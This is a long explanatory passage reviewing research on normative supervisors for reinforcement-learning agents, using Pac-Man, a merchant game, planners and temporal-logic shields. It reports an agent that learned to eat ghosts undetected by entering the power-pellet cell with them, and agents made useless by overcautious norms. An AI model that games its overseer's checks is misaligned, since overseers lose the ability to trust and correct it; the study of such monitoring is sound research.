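Under the constitutive norms, moving north counts as entering danger if it would take Pac-Man into the area while a ghost is within range of the area. Pac-Man may enter when no ghost is near. The rule covers both the dead ends and the power pellets.

The team first tested the rule with the agent trained on 100 games, and again in 2022 with one trained on 250.

| Training games | Test games | Danger rule | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
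| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | No | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 100 | Yes | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 1000 | No | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 250 | 1000 | Yes | 90.1% | 1361.06 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Neufeld and colleagues wrote that the additional norms led to full compliance in the first test, but the drop from 0.01 to 0.00 blue ghosts eaten per game is a difference of one ghost in 100 games. If Pac-Man ate a blue ghost once every 100 games on average, he would still eat none in about 37% of 100-game tests. The drop in games won, from 94% to 87%, is also weak evidence of an effect, and it did not recur in the longer test.

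The longer test cannot show that the rule works either, because the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without it. The team attributes this to the training. For example, the dead-end region contains no food pellets, so an agent that has learned to play well has little reason to go there. The lack of violations thus depended partly on the agent's policy, and violations might return under a different one.

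The case for the rule is mainly logical. It forbids the moves that led to the known problems, even if the policy ranks them highest, and it had no visible downside in the longer test. Neufeld and colleagues recommend it as additional security for these reasons. They also conclude that a poorly trained agent can be useful for testing a norm base, since it gets into situations that a better one avoids.

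A later experiment suggests that the power-pellet gap was worth closing. Neufeld trained an agent in the miniature game while the supervisor filtered its moves. With the supervisor still on after training, the agent ate 0.138 ghosts per game, but the supervisor issued no violation reports. The agent had learned to enter the power pellet's cell at the same moment as the ghost, which earned it the points for eating the ghost in a way the supervisor could not detect.

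When Neufeld added a danger rule for that cell, the number fell to zero and the agent won about as often as before. This is a much larger effect than one ghost in 100 games, but the rule in this experiment was stricter. It kept Pac-Man away from the power pellet altogether, so the ghost could never become scared and Pac-Man could never eat it.

### Gentle murder

The danger rule is meant to prevent violations, whereas contrary-to-duty obligations apply when violations happen anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that such obligations are surprisingly hard to express in logic, because many systems turn a set of sentences that seems consistent into a contradiction.

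The stock example about murdering gently comes from a paradox that James Forrester published in 1984. It starts from three sentences:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.

Most people would accept that all three sentences could be true, but *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) explains how they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Sentences 2 and 3 together imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, and in this logic, if one act entails another, an obligation to do the first entails an obligation to do the second. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts sentence 1.

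Forrester suggested that logicians might have to give up the principle that if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it entails. This would be a serious loss for standard deontic logic. *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) replies that the puzzle is much less deep than he thought. One common response is that the obligation covers only the gentleness, not the murder. *The Simplest Solution* agrees with Forrester that the usual form of this response fails, but argues that a refined version can work.

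Logicians are still proposing answers to contrary-to-duty puzzles. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) observes that people handle them easily and argues that a solution in logic should therefore be simple too.

The murder example relies on an intuitive ranking of outcomes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 2* course notes, no killing is best, but a gentle killing is better than a violent one. A supervisor that can rank forbidden actions can already represent this ranking.

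Treating the second duty as an exception to the first would permit something that should count as a violation. Hatschka and colleagues show this with another standard example, in which a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is still a violation, though a lesser one than a fence of another colour. Rewriting the norms as "there may be a fence if it is white" would make a white fence fully acceptable. The example also includes a real exception for cottages by the sea. These may have a fence of any colour, because the second duty applies only when the first is violated, and the first does not apply to them.

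### If you eat a ghost, do it standing still

"Passive vegan" Pac-Man has the same structure. He must not eat ghosts, but if he does eat one, he must do it while standing still. Neufeld and colleagues write the second duty as one rule:

- ctd: eat(ghost) ⇒O Stop

The supervisor also needs to recognise that a move would amount to eating, so they add a rule for each action. The one for North is:

- north: scared(ghost), inNorthRange, O(North) ⇒O eat(ghost)

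This resembles the troublesome step in Forrester's paradox, because it derives an obligation to eat from an obligation to move. Neufeld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by ranking these new rules above the vegan rule. The derived obligation doesn't affect Pac-Man anyway, because the supervisor discards a scoring run's conclusions and keeps only the counts.

The ctd rule applies when Pac-Man eats a ghost, but the north rule establishes only that he ought to. Neufeld's dissertation therefore adds a constitutive rule, under which assuming the move also establishes that he eats the ghost.

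The team tried the new duty on a state from a violation report. One scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man, and the other was just around the corner to the north-west. With the vegan norm base alone, the supervisor rated all of Pac-Man's options equally bad and left the choice to the policy. After the team added the ctd rule, the supervisor returned only Stop.

The change results from how the supervisor scores each action. Whichever action it assumes, Pac-Man counts as eating a ghost, so the duty to stand still comes into force. If the assumed action is Stop, the log lists the ctd rule as applied, which raises the score by one. If it is East or West, the log lists the rule as defeated, which lowers the score by one, because Pac-Man cannot both move and stand still. Stop would still violate the vegan norm, and the supervisor would still write a violation report.

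This demonstration covers a single state, and the team did not report full games with the new rule. But Neufeld tested a contrary-to-duty obligation over a complete run of another game, where a merchant travels through a forest collecting wood and ore. One norm forbids the merchant to enter dangerous areas, but the map has no route that avoids them all. A second norm requires the merchant, when attacked, to negotiate by giving up the goods it is carrying.

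With the dissertation's alternative procedure, the merchant entered the first dangerous area because it had no other way through, and it unloaded its goods when attacked. Later it could choose between another dangerous area and a safe route, and it took the safe route. The supervisor did not treat the duty to negotiate when in danger as permission to break the duty to avoid danger.

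## Cautious Pac-Man: what a one-step check cannot foresee

Vegetarian Pac-Man's danger rule applied only while a ghost was near. Neufeld and colleagues also tried two stricter versions of the rule on vegan Pac-Man, and he played very badly under both. The supervisor checks one move at a time and the policy doesn't take the norms into account, so neither plans around a ban.

### Two bans that ruined the game

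If Pac-Man never ate a power pellet, no ghost would become scared and he could not break the vegan norm. The "cautious" norm base therefore counts the power pellets' cells as danger and forbids Pac-Man to enter them, whether or not a ghost is near. The "over-cautious" norm base does the same for the 3 × 4 regions that contain the power pellets.

The hungry agent played 1000 games with each norm base:

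| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Highest score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 1708 | 0.043 |
| Cautious | 13.9% | 28.36 | 1340 | 0 |
| Over-cautious | 0% | −174.95 | 176 | 0 |

Over-cautious Pac-Man could not win, because he has to eat every food pellet and some are in the forbidden regions. The team made the ban too wide on purpose. They say an agent that puts its norms ahead of its task is desirable in some applications, but not all.

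The cautious result is more surprising. Pac-Man failed to win about six games in seven, even though power pellets do not count as food and he can clear the maze without them. His best game came within 30 points of the vegan ceiling of 1370.

One of the two reasons Neufeld and colleagues give is that the ban creates four new places where ghosts can trap Pac-Man, since he can no longer leave through a power pellet's cell. The ghosts are not scared in this version, so a trapped Pac-Man loses the game. He could save himself by eating the power pellet, but the supervisor removes that move. The norms protect only the ghosts, so Pac-Man does not violate them by waiting to be eaten.

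The other reason is that the policy still ranks the move that the supervisor has removed highest. This can leave Pac-Man standing still, as the following invented Q-values show. Suppose the power pellet is in the next cell to the east, most of the remaining food lies beyond it, and going east has a Q-value of 100. Pac-Man loses one point per step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

- If Pac-Man stops, he loses a point and can go east on the next move, so the Q-value of stopping is −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89.
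- If he goes west, he has to come back before he can go east, so the Q-value of going west is −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1.

The supervisor removes East, so the policy picks Stop, the best remaining action. But the Q-value of Stop is calculated as if Pac-Man will go east next, and the supervisor will remove that move again. He stays there until the ghosts' movements change the Q-values enough that the policy picks another action, and a ghost may catch him first.

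Neufeld and colleagues call this a shortcoming of fully separating the policy from the norms. A policy that had learned about the ban would have assigned a low value to stopping and taken another route.

A newer supervisor that also judges one action at a time has a similar problem. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) tested it on a simulated taxi that must head for safety if a hurricane develops. Over 100 episodes, the taxi delivered its passenger 98% of the time without the supervisor and 55% with it. Part of that drop is intended, because the norms put safety ahead of delivery in an emergency. But the taxi also sometimes ran out of time because it waited too long at a safe point, and the published figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

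### Four compliant moves into a trap

A one-step check can also fail to prevent the violation it was designed for. In this constructed example, a row of six cells runs from west to east. Cell 6 is a dead end, and cell 3 is a junction with a corridor leading north. Pac-Man is at the junction, a scared ghost is coming from the west, and cells 4 to 6 contain food. The ghost moves one cell per step, which is the most the range rule allows for, although scared ghosts in the game are slower.

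| Move | Pac-Man | Ghost | Compliant actions | Policy's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cell 3 | Cell 1 | North, East, Stop | East |
| 2 | Cell 4 | Cell 2 | East, Stop | East |
| 3 | Cell 5 | Cell 3 | East, Stop | East |
| 4 | Cell 6 | Cell 4 | Stop | Stop |
| 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 5 | None | |

Every action Pac-Man takes is compliant, but at move 5 he has no compliant action left. His mistake is going east at move 1. After that, he cannot get back to the junction before the ghost, so he can avoid this outcome only if the ghost turns north there. It happens to continue east, and ghosts do not turn round in corridors.

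The supervisor writes its violation report at move 5. The report would show Pac-Man in a dead end with a ghost beside him, but not the choice that put him there. The supervisor can also log its conclusions at every step, and an auditor would need that log to trace the violation back to move 1.

Hatschka and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their own one-step supervisor. Their example is the instruction to see to it that a child stays dry, which requires not pouring water on the child and also keeping the child indoors when it is about to rain. They say such norms can be cumbersome to encode when an action leads to a violation only indirectly.

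One remedy is to forbid the first step into the trap, as the danger rule does. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies when this can work. It considers a "guard", a function that determines which next states are allowed, based on what has happened so far. Ideally, a guard prevents every violation, allows all compliant behaviour and never leaves the system without a next state.

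They show that looking one step ahead is enough if a norm only requires the system to stay out of certain states, provided someone explicitly lists the prohibited next states. In the corridor example, the list would have to include "Pac-Man in cell 4, ghost in cell 2", although nothing is wrong with that position in itself. Other norms concern whole sequences of events, and for some of these the guard must look as far ahead as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state. Even a small maze has a vast number of states.

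Shields, a related technique, work out which moves to block before the agent starts. Neufeld and colleagues wrote their danger rules by hand, but acknowledge that people may not always be able to find coherent or feasible ones. The cautious norm base shows how easily such a rule can block too much.

### Chance, and the consequences of illegal actions

Alcaraz makes two objections to the original supervisor. The first is that it cannot deal with chance, because an action that is legal now may later lead to an unavoidable violation. This is fair, except that the range rule allows for chance within a single move, though not over two or more.

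The second objection concerns an agent that is already trapped and must choose among illegal actions. It learned in training what reward to expect from each action, but not what further violations might follow. The lesser-evil score does not predict these violations either, because it counts only the rules that an action breaks now. Suppose two forbidden moves have the same score, but one leads into the open maze and the other towards a second scared ghost. The supervisor passes both to the policy, and a policy that favours eating ghosts may well choose the second.

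In discussing a related supervisor called Jiminy, Alcaraz also points out that it is sometimes better to commit a violation now than to be forced into a worse one later. Suppose a car can either cross a solid line now or stay in its lane and be unable to avoid a collision three seconds later. Staying in the lane is compliant now, so a one-step filter removes the option of crossing. By the time no compliant action remains, it may be too late to cross.

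An agent could learn during training to predict the violations its actions lead to. Another solution is to give the supervisor a planner and leave the trained policy unchanged.

### Planning with answer sets

In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) built such a planner for norms that people add after training. Their example is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Its owner could retrain it with a new norm, but that takes time, and the planner is meant to keep the car in service until the retraining is done.

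Like Hatschka and colleagues' supervisor, the planner uses answer set programming with weak constraints. A rule in such a program can list alternatives, such as "at each step, the agent moves north, south, east or west", so each solution, or answer set, can contain a different plan. The solver rejects any plan that breaks an ordinary constraint, but only penalizes a plan that breaks a weak one.

Adam and Eiter call the result a policy fix. It is a changed policy π′ that minimises

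the maximum, over all possible futures, of Σ p(Φ, s, t)

Here Φ is the norm, and p(Φ, s, t) is the penalty for violating it in state s at time t. The sum is the total penalty over one possible future. The planner takes the maximum of these totals, so it scores each policy by the worst future that could follow from it. If several policies are equally good, the planner picks the one closest to what the agent learned, using the ranking of actions by Q-value.

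Solving this exactly would take far too long for an agent that has to act, so Adam and Eiter plan only k steps ahead. The agent carries out the first step or two and then plans again. They note that the original supervisor amounts to the case k = 1.

Adam and Eiter's program first guesses a sequence of k actions and then checks whether anything the surroundings might do could make the plan fail. A simpler check, for whether the plan can succeed, would accept a plan that works only if the ghost happens to turn away. Checking for possible failure is much harder to compute. A creature that can move in four directions has 4,096 possible paths over six steps, and two such creatures have almost 17 million combinations of paths.

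In the corridor example, planning five steps ahead would keep Pac-Man out of the trap. Every five-step plan that starts with East can end with Pac-Man eating a ghost, so the planner would send Pac-Man north if the north corridor is not a dead end. Planning four steps ahead would not be enough. East would still look safe at move 1, and the planner would detect the danger only at move 2, when escape would no longer be guaranteed.

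### Gardens, mazes and a router

Adam and Eiter first tested the planner in a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. It kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters, and a norm added after training forbids killing. The frogs move at random. To save time, the planner considers only the cells within a certain radius of the agent. These are the results for grids of 100 × 100 cells with 250 plants and 250 frogs:

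| Steps planned | Radius | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Average time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planner | | 4.00 | 2.80 | 0.05 s |
| 1 | 3 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| 4 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| 6 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| 6 | 5 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6.53 s |

Planning four steps ahead instead of one roughly halved the number of plants killed and cut the number of frogs killed by more than a third. Planning further ahead helped little, and the time it took rose steeply. The largest setting took almost 55 seconds to start up. Carrying out two steps of each plan before planning again halved the average time and made compliance only slightly worse.

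The one-step agent killed some plants even though a one-step check can always detect a plant in the next cell, probably because of how Adam and Eiter kept the agent from getting stuck. They penalised plans that return to an earlier state, and gave the learned policy more weight each time the agent revisited a cell. An agent in a pocket closed off by plants would therefore eventually walk over one. The original supervisor would have kept the agent in the pocket, as it did with cautious Pac-Man.

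The planner therefore weighs violations against reward, which brings back the problem of deciding how heavily to penalise the breaking of a norm. The penalties are at least written in the program, where people can read and change them without retraining the agent. Adam and Eiter penalise early violations more heavily than later ones. This makes sense if a ghost may yet turn away, but it could also lead the planner to put off a small violation and end up with a larger one.

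In Pac-Man, the team ran each setting 1000 times. These are the results for the hungry agent with the vegan norm and a radius of 5:

| Maze | Steps planned | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 × 11, two ghosts | No planner | 92% | 1559 | 1.65 |
| 20 × 11, two ghosts | 1 | 91% | 1209 | 0.02 |
| 20 × 11, two ghosts | 6 | 95% | 1257 | 0.02 |
| 28 × 27, four ghosts | No planner | 81% | 2581 | 2.28 |
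| 28 × 27, four ghosts | 1 | 78% | 2023 | 0.09 |
| 28 × 27, four ghosts | 6 | 88% | 2212 | 0.03 |

In the smaller maze, planning further ahead did not reduce the number of ghosts eaten, because a one-step check already prevented nearly all violations. Traps like the one in the corridor must be rare there. In the larger maze, which has more ghosts, planning further ahead cut the number eaten by about two thirds.

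The clearer benefit of planning is that the agent wins more games. In the larger maze, the agent with six-step plans won 88% of its games, more than it won with no norm. The one-step agent also gave up chasing scared ghosts but won only 78%, so giving up the chase can't explain the higher win rate. Adam and Eiter did not test the ban on power pellets, so it is unknown how much of cautious Pac-Man's losses a planner would recover.

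The average planning time in Pac-Man was at most 54 milliseconds on a 24-core server, while SPINdle's ordinary checks took about one millisecond on a laptop.

In the last experiment, which had no maze or learned policy, a network router stored copies of content in a small cache and normally discarded whatever had gone unused the longest. One norm forbade keeping news for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade discarding government content less than 20 steps old. Across five simulated scenarios, three-step plans cut violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370. Violations of the government-content norm fell to zero in four scenarios, but only from 95 to 88 in the fifth, where requests for government content filled the cache and made violations unavoidable.

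### The planner's model of the world

Unlike the original supervisor, the planner needs a model of the agent's surroundings, with rules for what each action does, where the walls are and how every ghost or frog might move. Someone has to write these rules, and mistakes in them can lead to bad plans.

*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025), a thesis, shows what can happen when the planning model is incomplete. The agent crosses a slippery frozen lake while a second bot moves around. It uses answer set planning during training, but its model treats the result of each move as certain and leaves out how the other bot moves. Planning sped up learning, and the agent learned norms about fixed features of the lake, but it had much more trouble with norms that depended on the moving bot.

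An agent with such a model can follow a compliant plan and still break a norm when it slips or the other bot gets in its way. An auditor investigating the violation then has to check the model of the ice as well as the norms.

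## Using the supervisor as a teacher during training

An agent that learns the norms during training can avoid traps without a planner or a written model of its surroundings. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route runs into a private road it may not enter. A filter would act only when the car reached that road, so the car would have to turn round. If it had arrived by a one-way street, it would break a rule whatever it did. A car that had learned the norms could have taken another route from the start.

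### Training behind the filter

The simplest way to involve the supervisor in training is to leave its filter on, so that the agent tries a forbidden action only when it has no compliant one. Neufeld tried this first, and it mostly failed. In the miniature Pac-Man game, an agent trained this way still ate 0.478 ghosts per game once the filter was off, compared with 0.851 for an agent trained without norms. It also won only 54.8% of its games, down from 68.5%.

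Every Q-value starts at zero and changes only when the agent tries the action. The filter stopped the agent from trying forbidden actions, so many of their values stayed at zero, and the agent had not learned to avoid eating ghosts. When every compliant action had a negative value, a forbidden action with a value of zero looked like the best choice.

After training with the supervisor, the hungry agent ate about 1.5 ghosts per game in the larger maze, almost as many as without norms. Pac-Man sometimes had no compliant action in that maze, so he ate ghosts during training and collected the points for them.

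Training with the filter on helped when the filter stayed on afterwards and a danger rule closed the power-pellet loophole. The miniature agent then won 81.2% of its games, compared with 46.6% for an agent that had the filter only after training.

### A second signal for violations

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld let the agent break norms during training but penalised it each time. After each action, the theorem prover works out whether the norms forbid it. The agent receives two numbers, the usual reward r and a violation signal v:

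v(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives +∂O ¬a, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns the Q-value from r, as before, and a separate violation value, Q_V(s, a), from v through the same kind of update. The violation value is zero if the agent expects no violations after taking action a in state s, and it becomes more negative the more violations it expects.

This lets the agent anticipate violations that a one-step check would miss. In the corridor example from the previous section, going east at the junction breaks no norm, but it can leave Pac-Man in a dead end with a scared ghost beside him. An agent that has experienced this often enough in training will assign a negative violation value to going east.

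The discount factor determines how much weight the agent gives to future violations. At 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts for only about 0.35 of an immediate one, so the agent would choose two violations ten steps later over one now. Alcaraz therefore advises setting the discount factor for violation values to 1, provided that every run of the task ends.

Alcaraz also explains why it would be too crude to combine the two signals by multiplying the reward by zero whenever a norm is violated. If Pac-Man were about to lose 500 points, breaking a norm would raise his reward to zero. Breaking two norms would also give the same reward as breaking one.

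### Two ways to choose an action

The agent has two values for each action, so it needs a rule for using both to choose an action. The table shows invented values for the earlier junction, where a scared ghost is two cells to the west. A one-step filter would remove only West, and the policy would then pick East.

| Action | Q | Q_V | Q + 100 × Q_V | Q + 300 × Q_V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
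| West | 210 | −1.2 | 90 | −150 |
| East | 90 | −0.4 | 50 | −30 |
| Stop | 60 | −0.1 | 50 | 30 |
| North | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Neufeld tested two rules. Linear scalarization adds the two values after multiplying the violation value by a weight w, and picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) + w · Q_V(s, a)

With a weight of 100, Pac-Man goes west and probably eats the ghost. With a weight of 300, he goes north.

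The other rule is thresholded lexicographic selection. Lexicographic selection works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The threshold is the lowest violation value that the designer will accept. Alcaraz sets the rule out as a procedure, which for these two values comes to:

1. Start with all the available actions.
2. Keep those whose violation value is at or above the threshold.
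3. If there are none, keep those with the highest violation value instead.
4. Among the actions that remain, choose the one with the highest Q-value.

With a threshold of 0, only North passes the second step, so Pac-Man goes north. At −0.2, Stop also passes, and he stops because Stop has the higher Q-value. At −0.5, he goes east.

Neufeld used a threshold of 0. Violation values are never positive, so the agent always takes one of the actions with the highest violation value. The game score matters only when several actions tie.

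### Whether the size of the penalty matters

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves that the method works regardless of the penalty's size. If the penalty for each violation is 10 points instead of 1, every policy's expected penalty becomes ten times as large, so the policy with the smallest expected penalty still has the smallest. At the junction, the violation values become −12, −4, −1 and 0, and an agent with a threshold of 0 still goes north.

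The theorem covers only policies the paper calls "ethical", which do as well as possible on the violation signal alone. For an agent that accepts some violations in return for reward, the size of the penalty does matter. A threshold of −0.2 allows Stop when the penalty for a violation is 1 point but not when it is 10.

Linear scalarization uses a weighted sum, so the agent's choice depends on the weight multiplied by the penalty. With a weight of 100, Pac-Man goes west at the junction if the penalty is 1 and north if it is 10. Neufeld relies on the result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a suitable weight exists, but someone still has to find it, so the problem of setting the right penalty becomes one of setting the right weight.

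A threshold of 0 avoids having to choose the size of a penalty, but only by giving the norms absolute priority over the task. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that when every course of action carries some risk of violation, the agent may ignore its task completely to make that risk slightly smaller. Their method uses neural networks and adds a penalty for each norm to the reward, so the size of the penalty matters again. They search for suitable penalties by training agents with different ones.

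### Benevolent Pac-Man

The norm base in the 2022 experiments has one regulative norm, which obliges Pac-Man to be benevolent. It never directly forbids eating ghosts, but under its constitutive norms, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. The prover has to derive from these norms which moves to penalise. The result is the same as with the vegan norm.

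In the miniature game, each agent trained for 9000 games and then played 1000 test games. The agents trained with the two selection rules produced identical results, so they share a row.

| Training | Supervisor on during test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
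| With violation signal | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| With violation signal | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with the violation signal cut the number of ghosts eaten by five sixths, and the agent won more games. It still ate 142 ghosts in 1000 games. Turning on the supervisor reduced that to one, so compliant moves must usually have been available, but the agent had not learned to choose them. The theorem is about the best possible policy, which the agent had not quite learned after 9000 games of training.

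Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, because an agent trained with the violation signal rarely plans moves that the filter removes. Pac-Man still ate one ghost, again because they entered the power pellet's cell together.

In the larger maze, the agent estimated both values from a few features and trained for 300 games. The two selection rules gave very different results. With thresholded selection, Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he could not violate any norms. A lower threshold would presumably have made him move, but someone would have had to decide how low to set it.

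Linear scalarization worked much better:

| Training | Supervisor on during test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game score only | No | 90.8% | 1545.91 | 1.669 |
| Game score only | Yes | 91.1% | 1216.41 | 0.043 |
| With violation signal | No | 91.9% | 1228.40 | 0.034 |
| With violation signal | Yes | 90.4% | 1204.47 | 0.021 |

Neufeld concludes that training was more effective than filtering, presumably because the trained agent learned to avoid some places where ghosts could trap it. But the difference, 34 ghosts against 43 in 1000 games, could easily be chance. The evidence that combining the two beats filtering alone is stronger, at 21 ghosts against 43.

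### A permission that the agent could not learn

Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue ghost. In the miniature game, the retrained agent went back to eating ghosts exactly as often as an agent with no norms.

In the larger maze, the permission had no effect. The agent still avoided both ghosts, although only the orange one was now off limits. One of its features was the number of ghosts within one step, whatever their colour, so it could not learn to treat the two ghosts differently. Neufeld replaced this count with a separate feature for each ghost, and the agent then ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game.

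The agent trained with the supervisor as a teacher also ate 20 forbidden orange ghosts in 1000 games. An agent trained only on the game score, with the supervisor filtering its moves, ate none. A filter can apply any distinction in the norm base, but a learning agent can apply only the distinctions that its features represent. Someone reading the norm base could not have told that the first agent was ignoring the permission.

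### Duties that a single penalty cannot teach

Neufeld's 2024 paper examined which norm bases these techniques could not handle. One problem is that every violating action gets the same penalty. If all the available actions break some norm, the agent has no incentive to choose the one that breaks the fewest, so it can't learn contrary-to-duty obligations.

The merchant who must stay out of danger, but negotiate if bandits attack, shows the problem. Neufeld trained him with the violation signal and thresholded selection. He took the correct route, entering only the dangerous area he could not avoid, but he fought the bandits when they attacked. He did so because fighting and unloading his goods had the same violation value, and fighting let him keep the goods.

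The other problem arises when the agent can fulfil a duty in more than one way, as with Pac-Man's duty to leave a junction. The merchant would have such a duty if singing to the bandits also counted as negotiating.

Neufeld therefore adopted the dissertation's alternative procedure, which assumes each action in turn. It defines the violations as

viol(s, a) = { ¬l : the prover derives +∂O l and −∂C l }

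Here l is any statement in the theory. The first mark means that l is obligatory, and the second means that the prover cannot establish l as a fact. For example, there is a violation if you ought to buy milk and the prover cannot establish that you have bought any.

The number of items in this set is the violation count. For the merchant under attack, it separates the actions that the single penalty treated alike:

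| Action | Is in a dangerous area | Fails to negotiate | Violation count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fight | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Unload | Yes | No | 1 |
| Sing (in the variant) | Yes | No | 1 |

During training, the agent stores this count for every action it tries. The count needs no extra run of the prover, because the prover's output already contains it. The agent then chooses in three steps:

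1. Keep the actions with the highest violation value.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the lowest violation count.
3. Among these, choose the one with the highest Q-value.

With this change, the merchant unloaded his goods when the bandits attacked. Singing was only a worked example, and the merchant in the experiment could not sing.

### Breaking a norm now to avoid two violations later

The procedure considers the violation value first because it covers the future, whereas the count covers only the present step. Neufeld tested the difference on a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, which the merchant could not avoid, he reached a fork where one branch led straight into a second dangerous area and the other looked safe but later forced him through two more. He took the first branch and broke the norm once instead of twice.

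This answers Alcaraz's objection that a one-step supervisor can't accept a small violation now to prevent worse ones later. It also means the agent will sometimes break a norm when it could comply. An observer at the fork would see the merchant walk into danger for no apparent reason. His choice comes from the violation values, which record the expected number of violations but not which ones or why.

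Neufeld proves that the policy minimises what the paper calls the expected non-compliance count, with later violations discounted. The name is slightly misleading, because the formula counts steps with at least one violation, so a step that breaks three norms counts once. Ignoring the discount, the agent would choose a route with one such step over a route with two steps that each break one norm, even though that means three violations instead of two. The violation count doesn't prevent this, because it only decides between actions with equal violation values.

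Such ties may also be rare outside simple games. Fighting and unloading tie because both end the attack, so what follows is the same. Where chance plays a larger part, two learned estimates will seldom be exactly equal, and the agent may never compare the counts.

### A lookup table instead of the theorem prover

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, and many of the runs repeat earlier ones. Neufeld proposes doing this work in advance. The verdict on an action depends only on the facts that the norms mention, so a program can run the prover once for each action under every combination of those facts and store the violation counts in a table, which Neufeld calls a normative filter. The table can replace the prover both during training and when the supervisor checks a trained agent's actions.

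For the merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut the training time by about 99.5%. The paper reports that 500 training games took 732.62 milliseconds with the prover and 3.34 milliseconds with the table. Those two times are probably in seconds, since 3.34 milliseconds would allow less than seven microseconds per game, but the unit doesn't affect the percentage.

The merchant is an easy case because his norms mention only two facts about the state, whether he is in a dangerous area and whether bandits are attacking him, which makes four combinations. Each further fact doubles the number, so 20 facts would make more than a million. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations that can never occur, but does not test this in the paper.

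### What the agent gives up by learning the norms

A trained agent chooses actions using numbers it learned from the norms, without consulting the norms again or having a proof to justify each choice. The violation values and counts also start at zero, which is the score of a perfectly compliant action, so an action the agent never tried in training will look compliant however many norms it breaks. Neufeld expects this to become a problem in larger environments, where training can't cover every state.

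Violations are also harder to explain. The supervisor can go back to the recorded state and show which norms the action broke, but not why the agent learned to choose it. As a partial remedy, Neufeld suggests that the agent turn the supervisor back on whenever it chooses an action with a violation count above zero, so that the supervisor can write a violation report for that state. This would not catch an action the agent had never tried, because its stored count would still be zero.

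The largest drawback, as when norms are built into the reward, is that the agent must be retrained when a norm changes. Neufeld points out that a live supervisor can prevent avoidable violations in the meantime. This works for a new prohibition, which the supervisor can enforce immediately by removing actions, but not for a new permission. If vegan Pac-Man is now allowed to eat orange ghosts, the supervisor can stop removing those moves, but an agent that has learned to avoid all ghosts will keep avoiding them until it is retrained.

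Neufeld recommends using both methods, with training to keep the agent out of traps and a live supervisor to catch avoidable violations and record the rest. The Pac-Man results support this, but using both methods requires running the prover, or looking up its stored verdicts, during and after training.

The two methods can also conflict. At the merchant's fork, the branch that looks safe is compliant, so a live supervisor would remove the other one. The merchant would then have to pass through two more dangerous areas instead of one. Neufeld acknowledges that always choosing the currently compliant action can lead to more violations later. Anyone who combines the methods therefore has to decide whether the supervisor may block a violation that the agent has learned to commit in order to avoid more violations later.

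## Norms over time: shields and restraining bolts

The original supervisor checks each action against the current facts, but many norms cover a stretch of time. If a merchant has to reach the market before sunset, no single step of a detour breaks the norm, but he has broken it if he hasn't arrived by then. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to stay within safety limits, often write such requirements in temporal logic. Two of their devices keep the requirements outside the policy: shields, which block actions, and restraining bolts, which change the reward.

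### Two norms in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes a trace, which is a record of what is true at each time step. It adds four operators to the usual "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

| Formula | True at a step if |
| --- | --- |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step until then |

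One sample norm applies to a robot on a grid with bombs. It must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps:

- G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ XX bomb)

The other applies to the merchant, who must visit the market before sunset after leaving home:

- G (home → ¬(¬market U sundown))

The part "¬market U sundown" is true if the merchant stays away from the market until the sun sets. The full formula rules this out whenever he starts from home.

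A program can track such a norm with a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between a few states. This one tracks the bomb norm:

| Current state | Robot is on a bomb | Robot is not on a bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | Go to 1 | Stay in 0 |
| 1 | Go to 2 | Go to 0 |
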